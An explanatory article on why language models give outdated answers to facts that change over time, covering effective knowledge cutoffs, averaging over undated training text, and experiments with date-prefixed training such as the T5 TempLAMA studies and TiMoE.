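# How language models revise facts that change over time, and whether dating their training text helps

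## How facts enter a language model and why they go out of date

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of the facts they can state from text that people wrote over many years. A model stays in use for a year or more after its training ends. During that time, governors leave office, footballers change clubs and regulators change safety limits, but a model that answers from its training alone can keep giving the old answer with no sign of doubt. Part of the problem is that the training text contains both old and new values, usually with nothing to show which came later.

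### From text to weights

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers, the weights, and training consists of adjusting them. For a training text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the procedure changes the weights θ so as to raise the sum

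Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ ; θ),

which makes each token that actually occurred more probable given the ones before it. Facts come in as a by-product. If many documents continue "The capital of Alaska is" with "Juneau", training raises the probability of "Juneau" in that position. The model has no separate table of facts, and no term in the formula stands for the date of the text.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model trains on web pages, books, news and code, normally in random order, so a page from 2012 may follow one from 2025. The model learns most of its facts during this stage. Mid-training, or continued pretraining, applies the same next-token objective to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. If that set includes newer text, the model can learn facts that were missing from pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning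 (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with the responses a developer wants. SFT changes the same weights, so it can also teach the model new facts, but its examples cover only a small fraction of what people ask about. Much of its effect is on how the model uses what it has already learned, including the form of an answer and when to decline to give one.

A model's score on factual questions can depend partly on whether it knows what form the answer should take. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested Google's T5, a model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, on facts from 2010 to 2018. The T5 they used had 737 million weights, which is very small by current standards. They scored the overlap between its answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100. A version trained on Wikipedia scored 5.4.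 After brief fine-tuning on questions of the same form about other subjects, it scored 17.8, although the fine-tuning supplied none of the facts in the test. Another T5 of the same size, trained for much longer on news articles from those years with a small proportion of the same practice questions mixed in, scored 28.1. The practice questions taught the model what kind of answer to give, and the further gain came mainly from training on more relevant text.

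The last way to give a model a new fact is to put it in the prompt, which requires no training. The prompt, or context, is the text a model receives when someone uses it. It consists of the question, any standing instructions from the developer, and any accompanying documents. A new fact placed there can appear in the answer immediately, but the model's weights don't change, so the fact has to be supplied again next time. The limit on prompt length is seldom an obstacle now. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a context of a million tokens, or about 555,000 words, for that model.

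### Facts that carry a time

A time-dependent fact is one whose correct value depends on the date. It has four parts: subject, relation, value and time. Two examples from Dhingra and colleagues are

(Cristiano Ronaldo, plays for, Real Madrid, 2012)
(Cristiano Ronaldo, plays for, Juventus FC, 2019).

A fact stated with its dates never becomes false. But most questions leave out the time, so their answers can go out of date. "Who does Ronaldo play for?" means "Who does he play for now?" To answer it, a model needs to know which teams he has played for, when he played for each, and what date to treat as the present. A model's own estimate of the current year is unreliable.

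The two examples belong to TempLAMA, a test set that the same researchers built from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. They looked for subjects whose value for some relation had changed since 2010, kept nine relations, and wrote a separate question for each year in which a value held, for a total of 50,310 questions. More than one value can hold at once, as when a footballer plays for a club and a national team, so they accepted any value valid in that year.

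Facts change at very different rates. A person's place of birth never changes. Alaska's capital could move but very probably will not, while its governor changes every few years. Dhingra and colleagues use the Alaskan pair to argue that a model should treat the period after its training differently for different facts. It can reasonably predict with confidence that Juneau will still be the capital in twenty years, but who will be governor then is close to unpredictable, so its confidence should be much lower. Some facts also change on a schedule. The NBA crowns a basketball champion every year and football has a World Cup every four, so a model that has learned the schedule could in principle infer that the champion it has stored is out of date, even though it could not name the new one.

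### Cutoff, release and use

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date, as reported by its developer, after which its training data contains no text. The developer releases the model some months later, after further training and testing. Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released on September 1, 2026 and will retire no sooner than September 1, 2027. By then, the newest text in the model's training data will be fourteen months old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Axios (2026) reported that model's debut on September 3, four months later, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

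In the third example, the cutoff may vary by subject. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states a cutoff of March 2026, but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google's *Gemini models* page lists January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which dates from November 2025. This suggests, but does not confirm, that Google added newer text on some subjects to a model whose main training ended much earlier. On the other subjects, the knowledge of Gemini 3.8 Flash would have been about nineteen months old in the week it was released.

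Developers do not all mean the same thing by a cutoff, and one developer may publish two. Anthropic separates the end of the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model knows the most and makes the fewest mistakes. For Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, announced on October 15, 2025 (*Claude 4.5 Haiku*), the reliable date is February 2025, five months before the training data ends in July 2025, according to the help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* may explain part of the difference, since it applies the February date to public text from the internet and also lists non-public data from other sources. The reliable date is more useful to someone asking a question, and it is closer to what researchers call an effective cutoff, the date up to which answers on a given subject are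 current.

Frequent releases help only users who switch to the newer model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5 and moved the cutoff forward by five months. The company's *Models overview* already recommends a successor, Fable 5.2. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, Fable 5, with a cutoff of January 2026, will remain available until at least June 2027. Google Cloud will keep Haiku 4.5 until at least December 7, 2026, more than twenty-one months past its reliable cutoff. Developers could instead keep training a model they have already released. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMLagBench* that developers seldom do this because it is expensive for large models and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages what the model has already learned.

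The same researchers devised a way for outsiders to check a reported cutoff. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then selected by hand 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known beforehand. They asked each model these questions, had a language model score the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for dates when the average score dropped. The average for xAI's Grok-4 stayed near 1.7 until late 2024, which fits the November 2024 cutoff that xAI reports. When asked, Grok-4 gave a cutoff a year too early, which is a good reason to take such dates from developers. The average for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff of July 2024.

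Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 on events up to February 2023 to 0.93 on those up to December 2024, and then to 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the drops may correspond to stages of training, with a full pretraining run into early 2023 and a lighter update afterwards. But scores for models from Moonshot, Mistral and Google first drop at almost the same point, in the last week of February 2023, and four companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage within days of one another. The questions may get harder there, or the public web text that all four companies use may have changed. The second drop is much stronger evidence of where the data ends, because it falls close to the reported cutoff of January 2025.

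### Three failures that look alike

Ronaldo left Real Madrid for Juventus in July 2018, after nine years. Three models could all answer "Real Madrid" when asked in early 2021 where he plays.

The first model's training text ends in May 2018, so it never saw the new value, and rewording the question will not make the model produce it. Pęzik and colleagues report a real and more worrying case. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed intervention. The model answered using older, less protective American thresholds, without a warning that its information might be out of date. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024, about four months after the model's probable cutoff. The person asking had no reason to think the answer depended on recent news.

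The second model's training text runs to October 2018 and includes three months of reports of Ronaldo at his new club, but nine years of reports of him at Real Madrid. The model still gives Real Madrid the higher probability. Including a date in the question may not help. When asked where Ronaldo played in September 2018, the model can still answer "Real Madrid" because it learned the change too weakly.

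The third model's text runs through 2020, and it has learned both values well. Asked about 2012, it answers "Real Madrid", and asked about 2019, it answers "Juventus". It goes wrong only when the question has no date. Its training text contains many present-tense sentences that put Ronaldo at Real Madrid, without the dates on which they were written. Dhingra and colleagues point out more generally that a standard language model has no information about which of its data is new and which is old. Even a model that had the clubs in the right order would still need roughly today's date.

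Putting a year in the question therefore helps distinguish the third failure from the second, and comparing the date of the change with the cutoff helps identify the first. In practice, the three are not always easy to separate. Refusals are even harder to interpret, because tuning can teach a model to decline questions about anything after a stated date, including things its pretraining covered. Models also differ widely in how often they refuse. When Pęzik and colleagues asked about events after the last drop in each model's score, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% and got most of the rest wrong.

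There are four ways to intervene. A developer can change the training text, for instance by putting a date in front of each document. This should help most with the third failure, because the dates give the model a way to tell old values from new ones. A developer can also order the text from oldest to newest, so that the latest value comes last in training, which might offset the influence of nine years of older reports. After training, a developer can edit a chosen fact directly in the weights. This could in principle fix values that were missing from the training text as well as values the model learned too weakly, but only for facts someone has thought to edit. Finally, the prompt can include today's date or a document that states the new value. This is the only option for people who use a model through a company's website, because they can't change its training or its weights.

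## What undated text does to changing facts

Suppose a model's training text covers five years, with the same number of documents about one person from each year. The documents from the first four years name employer A, and those from the latest year name employer B. None of the documents is dated, and training mixes them together. The model's best prediction is then 80% for A and 20% for B, so when asked where the person works, it will usually answer "A".

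### Averaging over the years

The 80/20 split follows from the training objective. If the model gives A a probability of p and B the rest, its average loss per document, in bits, is

−0.8 log₂ p − 0.2 log₂ (1 − p).

The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.72 bits. A model that put 80% on B, the current employer, would have a loss of 1.92 bits, so further training would push it back toward A. If the documents were dated, the model could reduce the loss to zero.

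Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, derive the general rule. Let Q(v) be the share of documents that give the value v, and r(v) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss is then

H(Q) + D(Q ‖ r),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how mixed the values are, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when r equals Q and positive otherwise. H(Q) depends only on the text, so the model does best by matching the mixture of all the values the fact has had. The order of those values makes no difference. If the year at B had come first, the best prediction would still be 80% for A.

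With equal coverage every year, B overtakes A only in the person's fifth year at B. The lag therefore depends on how long the old value lasted, which is why nine years of reports about Ronaldo at Real Madrid are so hard to outweigh. Real coverage is less even, since a change of job may make the news and produce extra documents naming B. Documents also contain clues to their age, such as the name of a colleague or a product. A question that contains the same clues can bring out the newer value, but "Where does she work?" contains none.

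Old pages that stay online shift the average further toward the past. Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects web pages repeatedly. Suppose someone writes one page a year about the person, every page stays up, and each annual crawl collects all of them. The first four crawls contain one, two, three and four pages naming A. The fifth contains those four old pages and one new page naming B. Combining the five crawls gives fourteen copies naming A and one naming B, and the best prediction for A rises from 80% to 93%. If this pattern continues, B overtakes A in its tenth year instead of its fifth. Removing the repeated pages would restore the original ratio, but developers often fail to find them all.

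Zhao and Zhu also trained models on biographies they had invented, so they knew every fact in the training text. They generated 25,000 people and wrote 1,000 short records about each, covering 2000 to 2024. The typical person changed employer ten times. They trained a model with 110 million weights on these records in random order, with the year on half of them. When a question included a year, the model gave a correct value for that year about 98% of the time. When the question had no year, it gave the latest value only 25% of the time. Learning when each value held did not make the model prefer the latest one.

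Results for a real model are harder to interpret. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave the latest value for 42% of a set of real changing facts. But it did no better on questions about past years (40%), so many of its errors probably occurred because it had never learned the facts well.

### Finding the effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to estimate one without access to the training data. They define it separately for each source of text, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model fits best. Their measure of fit is perplexity,

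exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

which is low when the model finds a text easy to predict. They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version they computed the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens. They then averaged the results by month, leaving out the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. Because the pages are the same every month, the differences come mainly from edits.

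For three model families trained on the Pile, an open dataset, perplexity had a sharp minimum on Wikipedia versions from March 2020. The Pile's copy of Wikipedia dates from that month, and the dataset's makers deliberately included it three times. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first LLaMA model, was trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

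Cheng and colleagues then searched RedPajama's training data for Wikipedia text and matched each document they found to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the documents came from versions before 2023. Most had arrived through Common Crawl, where even a crawl from 2023 can contain Wikipedia text dating back to 2016. The software that developers run to remove duplicates missed many copies, including pairs that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. RefinedWeb, another training set, excluded everything from wikipedia.org. A model trained only on RefinedWeb still fitted Wikipedia's version from around January 2020 best, because other websites had copied the articles.

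Removing duplicates can make a model less current. Pythia, one of the model families trained on the Pile, includes a version trained on deduplicated data, and that version has an earlier effective cutoff for Wikipedia than the original. Deduplication had removed the extra copies from March 2020 but left older versions from the web. As with the two employers, the result depends on how many copies of each version remain.

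For news, however, the effective cutoff matched the reported one. The Pile models' perplexity on *New York Times* articles began to rise with those published in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. This fits the averaging account, since an article about a new event has no earlier version.

Perplexity is an indirect measure of what a model will answer. Most of a page's wording stays the same from month to month, and a single date for all of Wikipedia can hide differences between facts. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) extended the perplexity measurements to five more models. It also tested two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 18 recurring facts, each phrased in three ways, and found that the answers did not clearly match a single year.

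### How far answers lagged in 2024

In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues measured the lag in models' answers. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They checked 200 by hand and found 92.5% sound. They then asked several models 9,000 of the questions without giving a date, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on its word overlap with the correct answer for each year.

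Meta's LLaMA 2 has a training cutoff of September 2022, but its largest version, with 70 billion weights, scored highest against the answers for 2019, at about 23. It scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022. When the researchers compared each answer with whichever year fitted it best, the score was 55.9. This test is lenient because the typical question had about seventeen different answers over the period, but the result suggests that many of the model's wrong answers had once been right.

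The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 other questions, paired with their answers for 2022. Neither these questions nor the test questions mentioned a year. The score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9, a gain of 62%. It seems that LLaMA 2 already held many newer values, and that fine-tuning made it more likely to use them when a question had no date. The model could not have learned the test answers from fine-tuning, since the two sets of questions came from different Wikipedia pages. The gain was also no larger on test questions that resembled the training ones. Practice with the format does not explain the gain either, because after fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years, the model scored highest on answers for 2015.

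Fine-tuning removed only part of the lag. Zhao and colleagues repeated it with other target years and scored each model on the answers for its own year. The model tuned to 2019 scored 33.0, compared with 27.9 for 2022 and 22.0 for 2023, which is after the cutoff. So LLaMA 2 had also learned the facts of 2022 less well than those of 2019, probably because its training text contained less about them. Results were mixed for models that developers had already tuned for general use. A version of ChatGPT with a September 2021 cutoff did best on 2021 answers among the years reported for it, while Tülu 2, a tuned version of LLaMA 2, still did better on earlier years than on 2022.

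### Larger and newer models

Larger models know more, but there is only weak evidence that they lag less. In the averaging account, the 80/20 split comes from the training text, and a larger model only reproduces it more closely. The measurements mostly fit this account. Cheng and colleagues found the same effective cutoff for Pythia models from under half a billion to 12 billion weights, and likewise for LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion. In *Set the Clock*, the score for 2022 rose from 10.4 for the smallest LLaMA 2 to 17.2 for the largest, but the score against the best-fitting year also rose, from 41.1 to 55.9. The first score was 25% of the second in the smallest model and 31% in the largest, a modest improvement.

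Size helps a model learn when things happened. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Bartek and Mikolov, 2024) tested whether models could match 1,150 events from 2022 and 2023 to the right month. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Llama 3.1 was right 16% of the time with 8 billion weights and 40% with 70 billion. Tuning the larger model to follow instructions lowered its accuracy to 35%.

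The more recent benchmark by Pęzik and colleagues (2025) measures how far a model's knowledge extends, but it shows little about averaging because most of its news questions have no older answer that could be mistaken for the right one. Two Gemma 3 models both have a reported cutoff of August 2024, but the larger model's last drop in score came with news from May 2024 and the smaller model's with news from January 2024. The smaller model's date is less certain because it scored only 0.36 out of 2 even before its drop.

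A newer release is not always more current, even if its reported cutoff is later. Google reported a cutoff of June 2024 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on this benchmark the last drop for both came in June 2024. The newer model declined to answer 99% of the questions after that point, so its tuning may have hidden some later knowledge. A model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

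The most recent evidence on changing facts comes from software. The correct way to call a function in a shared library can change from version to version, so the version number serves as the date. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested models on more than 16,000 functions across 29 versions of three Python libraries. They compared functions that had stayed the same with functions that developers had added, changed or withdrawn. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 92.3 out of 100 on the stable functions and 86.1 on the changing ones. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 80.2 and 68.9.

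The gap was small for old versions of the libraries and grew toward the newest, and the models' cutoffs did not explain the decline. Part of the cause may be that people have written less code for recent versions. But the models also mixed up versions. When they had to list a function's parameters from memory, roughly 6% to 14% of the parameters they listed belonged to a different version.

The three sizes of Qwen3.5 declined almost in parallel, with the larger ones scoring higher throughout. The gap did narrow in newer generations of OpenAI's models, though not at every step. It rose from 5.6 points for GPT-5.4 to 6.2 for GPT-5.5. In the main tests, the models answered without reasoning first. When Cipollone and colleagues allowed three of them to reason, scores on one library went up, but the gap still widened at the same rate from version to version.

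Why newer models do better is unclear, because their developers publish little about the training data. Longer training is one possible reason. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which knowledge models acquire late. They used eight models of the same design, each trained on pages from a single year's crawl between 2017 and 2024, and measured how much the loss on each of 16,239 test questions varied among them. High variation suggests that the web covered the question's topic unevenly from year to year. They then followed six other models through pretraining. Early on, they did about equally well on questions with high and low variation. By the end, the models did better on the high-variation questions in 34 of 36 comparisons, by 7.3 percentage points on average after correcting for guessing.

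Much of that advantage reflects how hard the questions were, and 1.4 points remained after Su and colleagues adjusted for several measures of difficulty. The questions, such as what makes a meteoroid a meteorite, also had fixed answers, so the study did not test whether models replace an old value with a new one. Longer training may help a model learn a new value that it has seen only a few times. But once it has learned both employers well, more training on the same undated documents will only bring it closer to 80% for A.

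## Training on text with its date attached

In the example of the two employers, the model settled on 80% for A because nothing in the documents showed whether they came from the first four years or the fifth. With a date in front of each document, the model can learn that documents from the first four years name A and documents from the fifth name B.

### What a date is worth

Ordinary pretraining raises the probability of a text, P(text). Training with dates raises the probability of the text given its date, P(text | date). For a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with date t, the procedure changes the weights θ so as to raise

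Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | t, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ ; θ).

Training on dated text differs from ordinary training only in that the model is also given each document's date. If the date is written as ordinary tokens, the developer must also choose whether to train the model to predict them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses in front of documents but did not train the model to predict the addresses, because doing so made the results slightly worse.

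For the two employers, dates lower the smallest possible loss from 0.72 bits per document to zero, so a date is worth 0.72 bits. Zhao and Zhu derive the general quantity,

MI(V; Y | I) = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y),

where I is the fact in question (a person and an attribute, such as employer), V is its value and Y is the year. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the value when only the fact is known. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the year is known too. Their difference is the mutual information between value and year, given the fact.

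For a place of birth, both terms are zero, so a date does not reduce the loss. For a fact that changes, the reduction depends heavily on how precisely the date locates the change. Suppose the person had moved to B halfway through the fifth year, with documents spread evenly over that year. Then 90% of all documents would name A, and the loss without dates would be 0.47 bits. Knowing only the year would reduce the average loss by 0.27 bits, to 0.20, because the fifth year's documents would still be split evenly between A and B. Knowing the month as well would reduce the loss to zero.

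In Zhao and Zhu's invented biographies, the year provided 0.69 bits of information per record when the records came in random order, but almost none when they came in date order, because neighboring records about a person then nearly always agree. These figures are upper limits on what a model can gain from the date, since it still has to learn to use the date and the person asking has to supply one.

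Zhao and Zhu also looked at how a model uses the year internally. They took 115 questions whose answer in some past year differed from the answer in 2024, and ran the model on each question once with each year. Then they copied one internal value at a time from the 2024 run into the past-year run, and measured how far the answer moved toward the one for 2024. In a model trained on shuffled records that all carried a year, the year already affected the values at the answer's position in the first of twelve layers.

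### Ways of attaching the date

The simplest method is to write the date as text. Dhingra and colleagues put a string such as "year: 2014" in front of each training sentence. This requires no change to the model, and a user can later put the same string in front of a question.

A date can also take the form of a sentence or a set of numbers, and the form can affect how the model responds to it. In *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation*, Cao and Wang (2022) fine-tuned BART, an older text-generation model, to summarize news, write short biographies and continue Wikipedia passages. They gave the date either as a sentence ("Today is 18 January 2015.") or as vectors computed from the day, month and year. Versions with a date beat the version without one in 49 of 56 comparisons. They then altered the dates on 2,000 examples from each test set. Outputs changed along with the date when it was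 a sentence, but with vectors they changed much less and in ways unrelated to time. A better score after adding dates therefore doesn't prove that the model is using them as dates.

Even the sentence form went wrong when the right answer required some knowledge of the world. For a report dated February 9, 2017, the model correctly described a News Corp loss as covering the three months to December. When the researchers changed the date to March 9, it described the loss as covering the first three months of the year, although that quarter had not ended.

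Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2021), in *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, instead gave each period a new token of its own, so that the model handled "2021" as a single unit distinct from the number in ordinary text. They used BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. Sometimes they hid the date token itself. The model therefore learned two things:

P(wᵢ | t, all the other words) and P(t | w₁, …, wₙ).

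A model trained on dated text can learn to predict a word given the date and to predict the date given the words. Training on the date prediction task, called time masking, lets the same model estimate when someone wrote a sentence.

It is also possible to leave the text alone and change the model. In attention, a model computes how much each token should draw on every other token. The standard formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V each hold one vector per token and d is the length of those vectors. Rosin and Radinsky (2022), in *Temporal Attention for Language Models*, added a matrix T that represents the date:

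softmax( Q (TᵀT/‖T‖) Kᵀ / √d ) V.

The date affects how strongly any two words in the text interact. The method was tested only on detecting words whose meaning had changed, with a few dozen target words each in English, German and Latin, so its effect on facts remains unknown.

Finally, a developer can train separate weights for each period and choose among them by date. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned T5 models of up to 3 billion weights on text from single years. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a "time vector" for each year. Averaging the vectors for the first and last years produced a model that did better on the years in between than the models fine-tuned on either of those two years. On a test of recognizing political affiliation, the score for the years in between rose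 from about 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.83 for models trained on the right year. The gain was tiny for predicting news text, and neither test required the model to state facts.

### The T5 experiments

Most of the direct evidence on dates and changing facts comes from Dhingra and colleagues. They started from public T5 models, which Google had pretrained on web text collected in April 2019, and trained them further on a million news articles from each year. They took each article's date from its web address or page code. They split the articles into sentences and hid a name or a date in each one for the model to fill in. For every thousand news sentences, they added one TempLAMA practice question.

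They trained three versions on the articles from 2010 to 2018. The Uniform model trained on them in random order without dates. The Temporal model trained on the same articles for the same 300,000 steps, but with the year in front. The Yearly version was a set of nine models, one for each year. Each question went to the model for its year, or to the 2018 model if it was about a later year. The overlap scores (F1) for the T5 model with 737 million weights were as follows:

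| Version | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no dates) | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| Yearly (nine models) | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Temporal (date prefix) | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

The prefix added 1.5 points on TempLAMA for the years in the training text and 2.4 points for later years. The nine yearly models did better on news from their own years, probably because news is full of short-lived facts. But they have nine times as many weights in total, and they did worse than the undated model on later news.

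The Uniform model did better than single-year models on answers that stayed correct for a long time, and worse on those that stayed correct for less than five years. The Temporal model struck a balance between the two. The Uniform model's individual answers fit the averaging account. Asked who headed the British government in 2011, it named Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the Temporal model named David Cameron. Training without dates can therefore lead a model to give an answer that only became true later, as well as one that is out of date.

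However, the Uniform model was trained without added years and apparently had none in the test questions either, so it could give only one answer to a question whose correct answer changed. The Temporal model received the year both times. Some of its advantage may come from having the year in the question, and 1.5 points is not much given that help. The Uniform model did see some dates in training, since about 4% of the news sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018.

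The date prefix helped the larger models more. On TempLAMA, over all years, it made little difference to the model with 110 million weights, which scored 20.7 without it and 20.5 with it. It raised the score from 26.6 to 28.2 for the model with 737 million weights, and from 28.4 to 30.5 for the one with 11 billion. Adding dates to the middle model improved its score almost as much as making it fifteen times larger. Three sizes are weak evidence that the trend extends to current models, especially as the gain on news stopped growing after the middle size. That gain was 0.8 points for the smallest model and 1.5 for both of the others.

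Covering a longer period reduced the gain from dating the text. Dhingra and colleagues trained another pair of models on news from 2004 to 2018 and tested them on news only. The Temporal model's lead on 2010–18 fell from 1.5 points to 1.3, and its lead on 2019–20 fell from 1.7 to 1.4. They suggest that a dated model has to learn each period's facts separately, so it has more to memorize and needs to be larger when the text covers a longer span. This could matter a good deal in practice, because web pretraining text covers decades.

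The improvement barely carried over to a harder test. After fine-tuning on CronQuestions, a set of 410,000 questions about dated facts, the middle-sized Temporal model gave exactly the right answer 5.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the Uniform model. For the models with 11 billion weights, the difference was 0.1 percentage points.

### Years after the training text ends

The Temporal model scored higher for 2019–20 because it was better at giving answers that had stayed the same since the training period. None of the models gave the right answer for facts that changed after that period. The prefix for 2019 probably leads the Temporal model to draw more on what it learned about 2018 than on what it learned about 2010.

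Its performance also dropped less on later text in general. Its perplexity on news rose by 20%, from 11.3 on text from 2010–18 to 13.6 on text from 2019–20, compared with 23% for the Uniform model and 71% for the Yearly models. A single year of text was evidently too little to train a model to do well on the next year's. The test is slightly too easy for all three, since the original T5 had already been trained on web pages from early 2019.

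Dhingra and colleagues then checked whether the models' confidence fell more for facts that are likely to change, such as the governor of Alaska, than for stable ones, such as its capital. They took questions that each model had answered correctly for 2018 and changed the year, up to 2029. Confidence fell for every model. In the Temporal model it fell noticeably faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had not, so the model had learned something about which facts tend to change.

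They also wrote 86 questions about the future locations of things, some of which move often (the NBA All-Star Game) and some never (the Space Needle in Seattle). For facts that rarely or never change, the Temporal model's uncertainty stayed nearly flat until 2022 and then began to rise. The rise is a mistake, because the Space Needle will still be in Seattle in 2029. Dated training seems to have improved the model's confidence for about four years past the end of its text. But 86 questions is a small sample, and the uncertainty measure also depends on how many plausible answers a question has.

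### Cheaper updates

Dates may also make it easier to add new facts without damaging old ones. To test this, Dhingra and colleagues trained their models further on a mixture of articles from 2019 and earlier years. The Uniform model improved on 2019 but got worse on 2010–18 whatever the mixture. The Temporal model got only slightly worse on those earlier years when at most 60% of the articles were from 2019. With an even mixture, it needed 10,000 more steps to match a dated model trained on all the years for 300,000 steps. The claim that dates allow updating with one-thirtieth as many steps comes from this comparison.

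The employer example shows why. Without dates, a new document naming B trains the model to answer B in the same context in which older documents trained it to answer A. If the documents are dated, the new one changes the prediction after "year: 2019" and can leave the prediction after "year: 2012" unchanged.

The figure of thirty leaves out the 300,000 steps already used to train the first model. The method also requires replay, meaning that the developer must keep the old articles and mix them back in, and the experiment added only one year. Zhao and Zhu's results suggest a smaller benefit, though they measured something different, the number of training steps needed to overwrite a single fact. Among models with 682 million weights trained on shuffled records, that number was typically 118 without dates and 87.5 with them.

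Models without date prefixes can also learn from new text without being retrained from scratch. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages collected after their cutoffs. Five of the six improved on questions about news from after the cutoff, and five of the six improved on earlier news. The researchers credit old pages that were still in the newer crawls, which acted as unplanned replay. There was still some forgetting. On true-or-false questions about the earlier period, OLMo 2 7B correctly answered 26% that it had previously got wrong, but missed 9% that it had previously got right.

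These results weaken the case that updating a model on undated text must damage its older knowledge. They are weaker evidence about facts that have both an old and a new value, because questions drawn from daily news, like those of Pęzik and colleagues, rarely have an earlier answer.

### Dates on historical newspapers

Beelen and van Strien (2022), in *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*, tried time masking on 19th-century British newspapers. They further trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on about half a billion tokens, putting the year of publication in front of each passage. In one example, they hid the pronoun before "Majesty's" in a sentence from 1866. The model filled in "her" if the date in front was 1860, when Victoria was queen, and "his" if it was 1810, when George III was king.

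Adding dates helped only slightly on average. Perplexity on short passages was 32.9 for a model trained on the newspapers without dates and 31.5 for one trained with them. It fell to 31.0 when the researchers hid the year in 25% of the passages instead of the usual 15%. Most of the improvement over the original DistilBERT, which had a perplexity of 354, came from training on the newspapers, with or without dates.

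The models learned much more about dating passages. Always guessing the most common year gave an average error of 13.9 years. The standard dated model was off by 8.2 years, and a model that had the year hidden 75% of the time was off by 6.1. Removing every mention of a year from the passages raised the second model's error only to 6.3, so it must have relied on other clues, such as vocabulary and subject matter. Writing the year as ordinary text gave slightly better perplexity and dating than using a special token.

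Adding dates hardly helped with other tasks. On recognizing a newspaper's political leaning, for instance, scores on a random sample rose from 0.663 without dates to between 0.667 and 0.672 with them. Beelen and van Strien call the evidence on such tasks mixed and say their models were probably undertrained.

### Separate experts for each period

A prefix still leaves all the years in one set of weights, so a question about 2015 can bring out something the model learned from 2020. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, used separate models to rule this out. They divided 100 billion tokens of web text into six two-year periods, from 2013–14 to 2023–24, and trained a GPT-2 model with 480 million weights on each, from scratch. For a question about a given date, the system ignores every model, or expert, from a later period. It combines the rest as

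P(next token) = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(next token),

where Pₖ is the prediction of expert k and the weights wₖ add up to one. The weights can be equal, or a small additional network can set them according to the question.

To test TiMoE, Faro and colleagues made 10,063 multiple-choice questions, partly from those in *Set the Clock*. Each question had one answer that was correct for its year, with wrong answers drawn mainly from earlier and later years. The best versions of TiMoE scored about 3 percentage points higher than open models with around 3 billion weights, and the researchers report roughly 15% fewer answers from the wrong period. TiMoE is similar in total size to those open models, because its six experts together have 2.9 billion weights.

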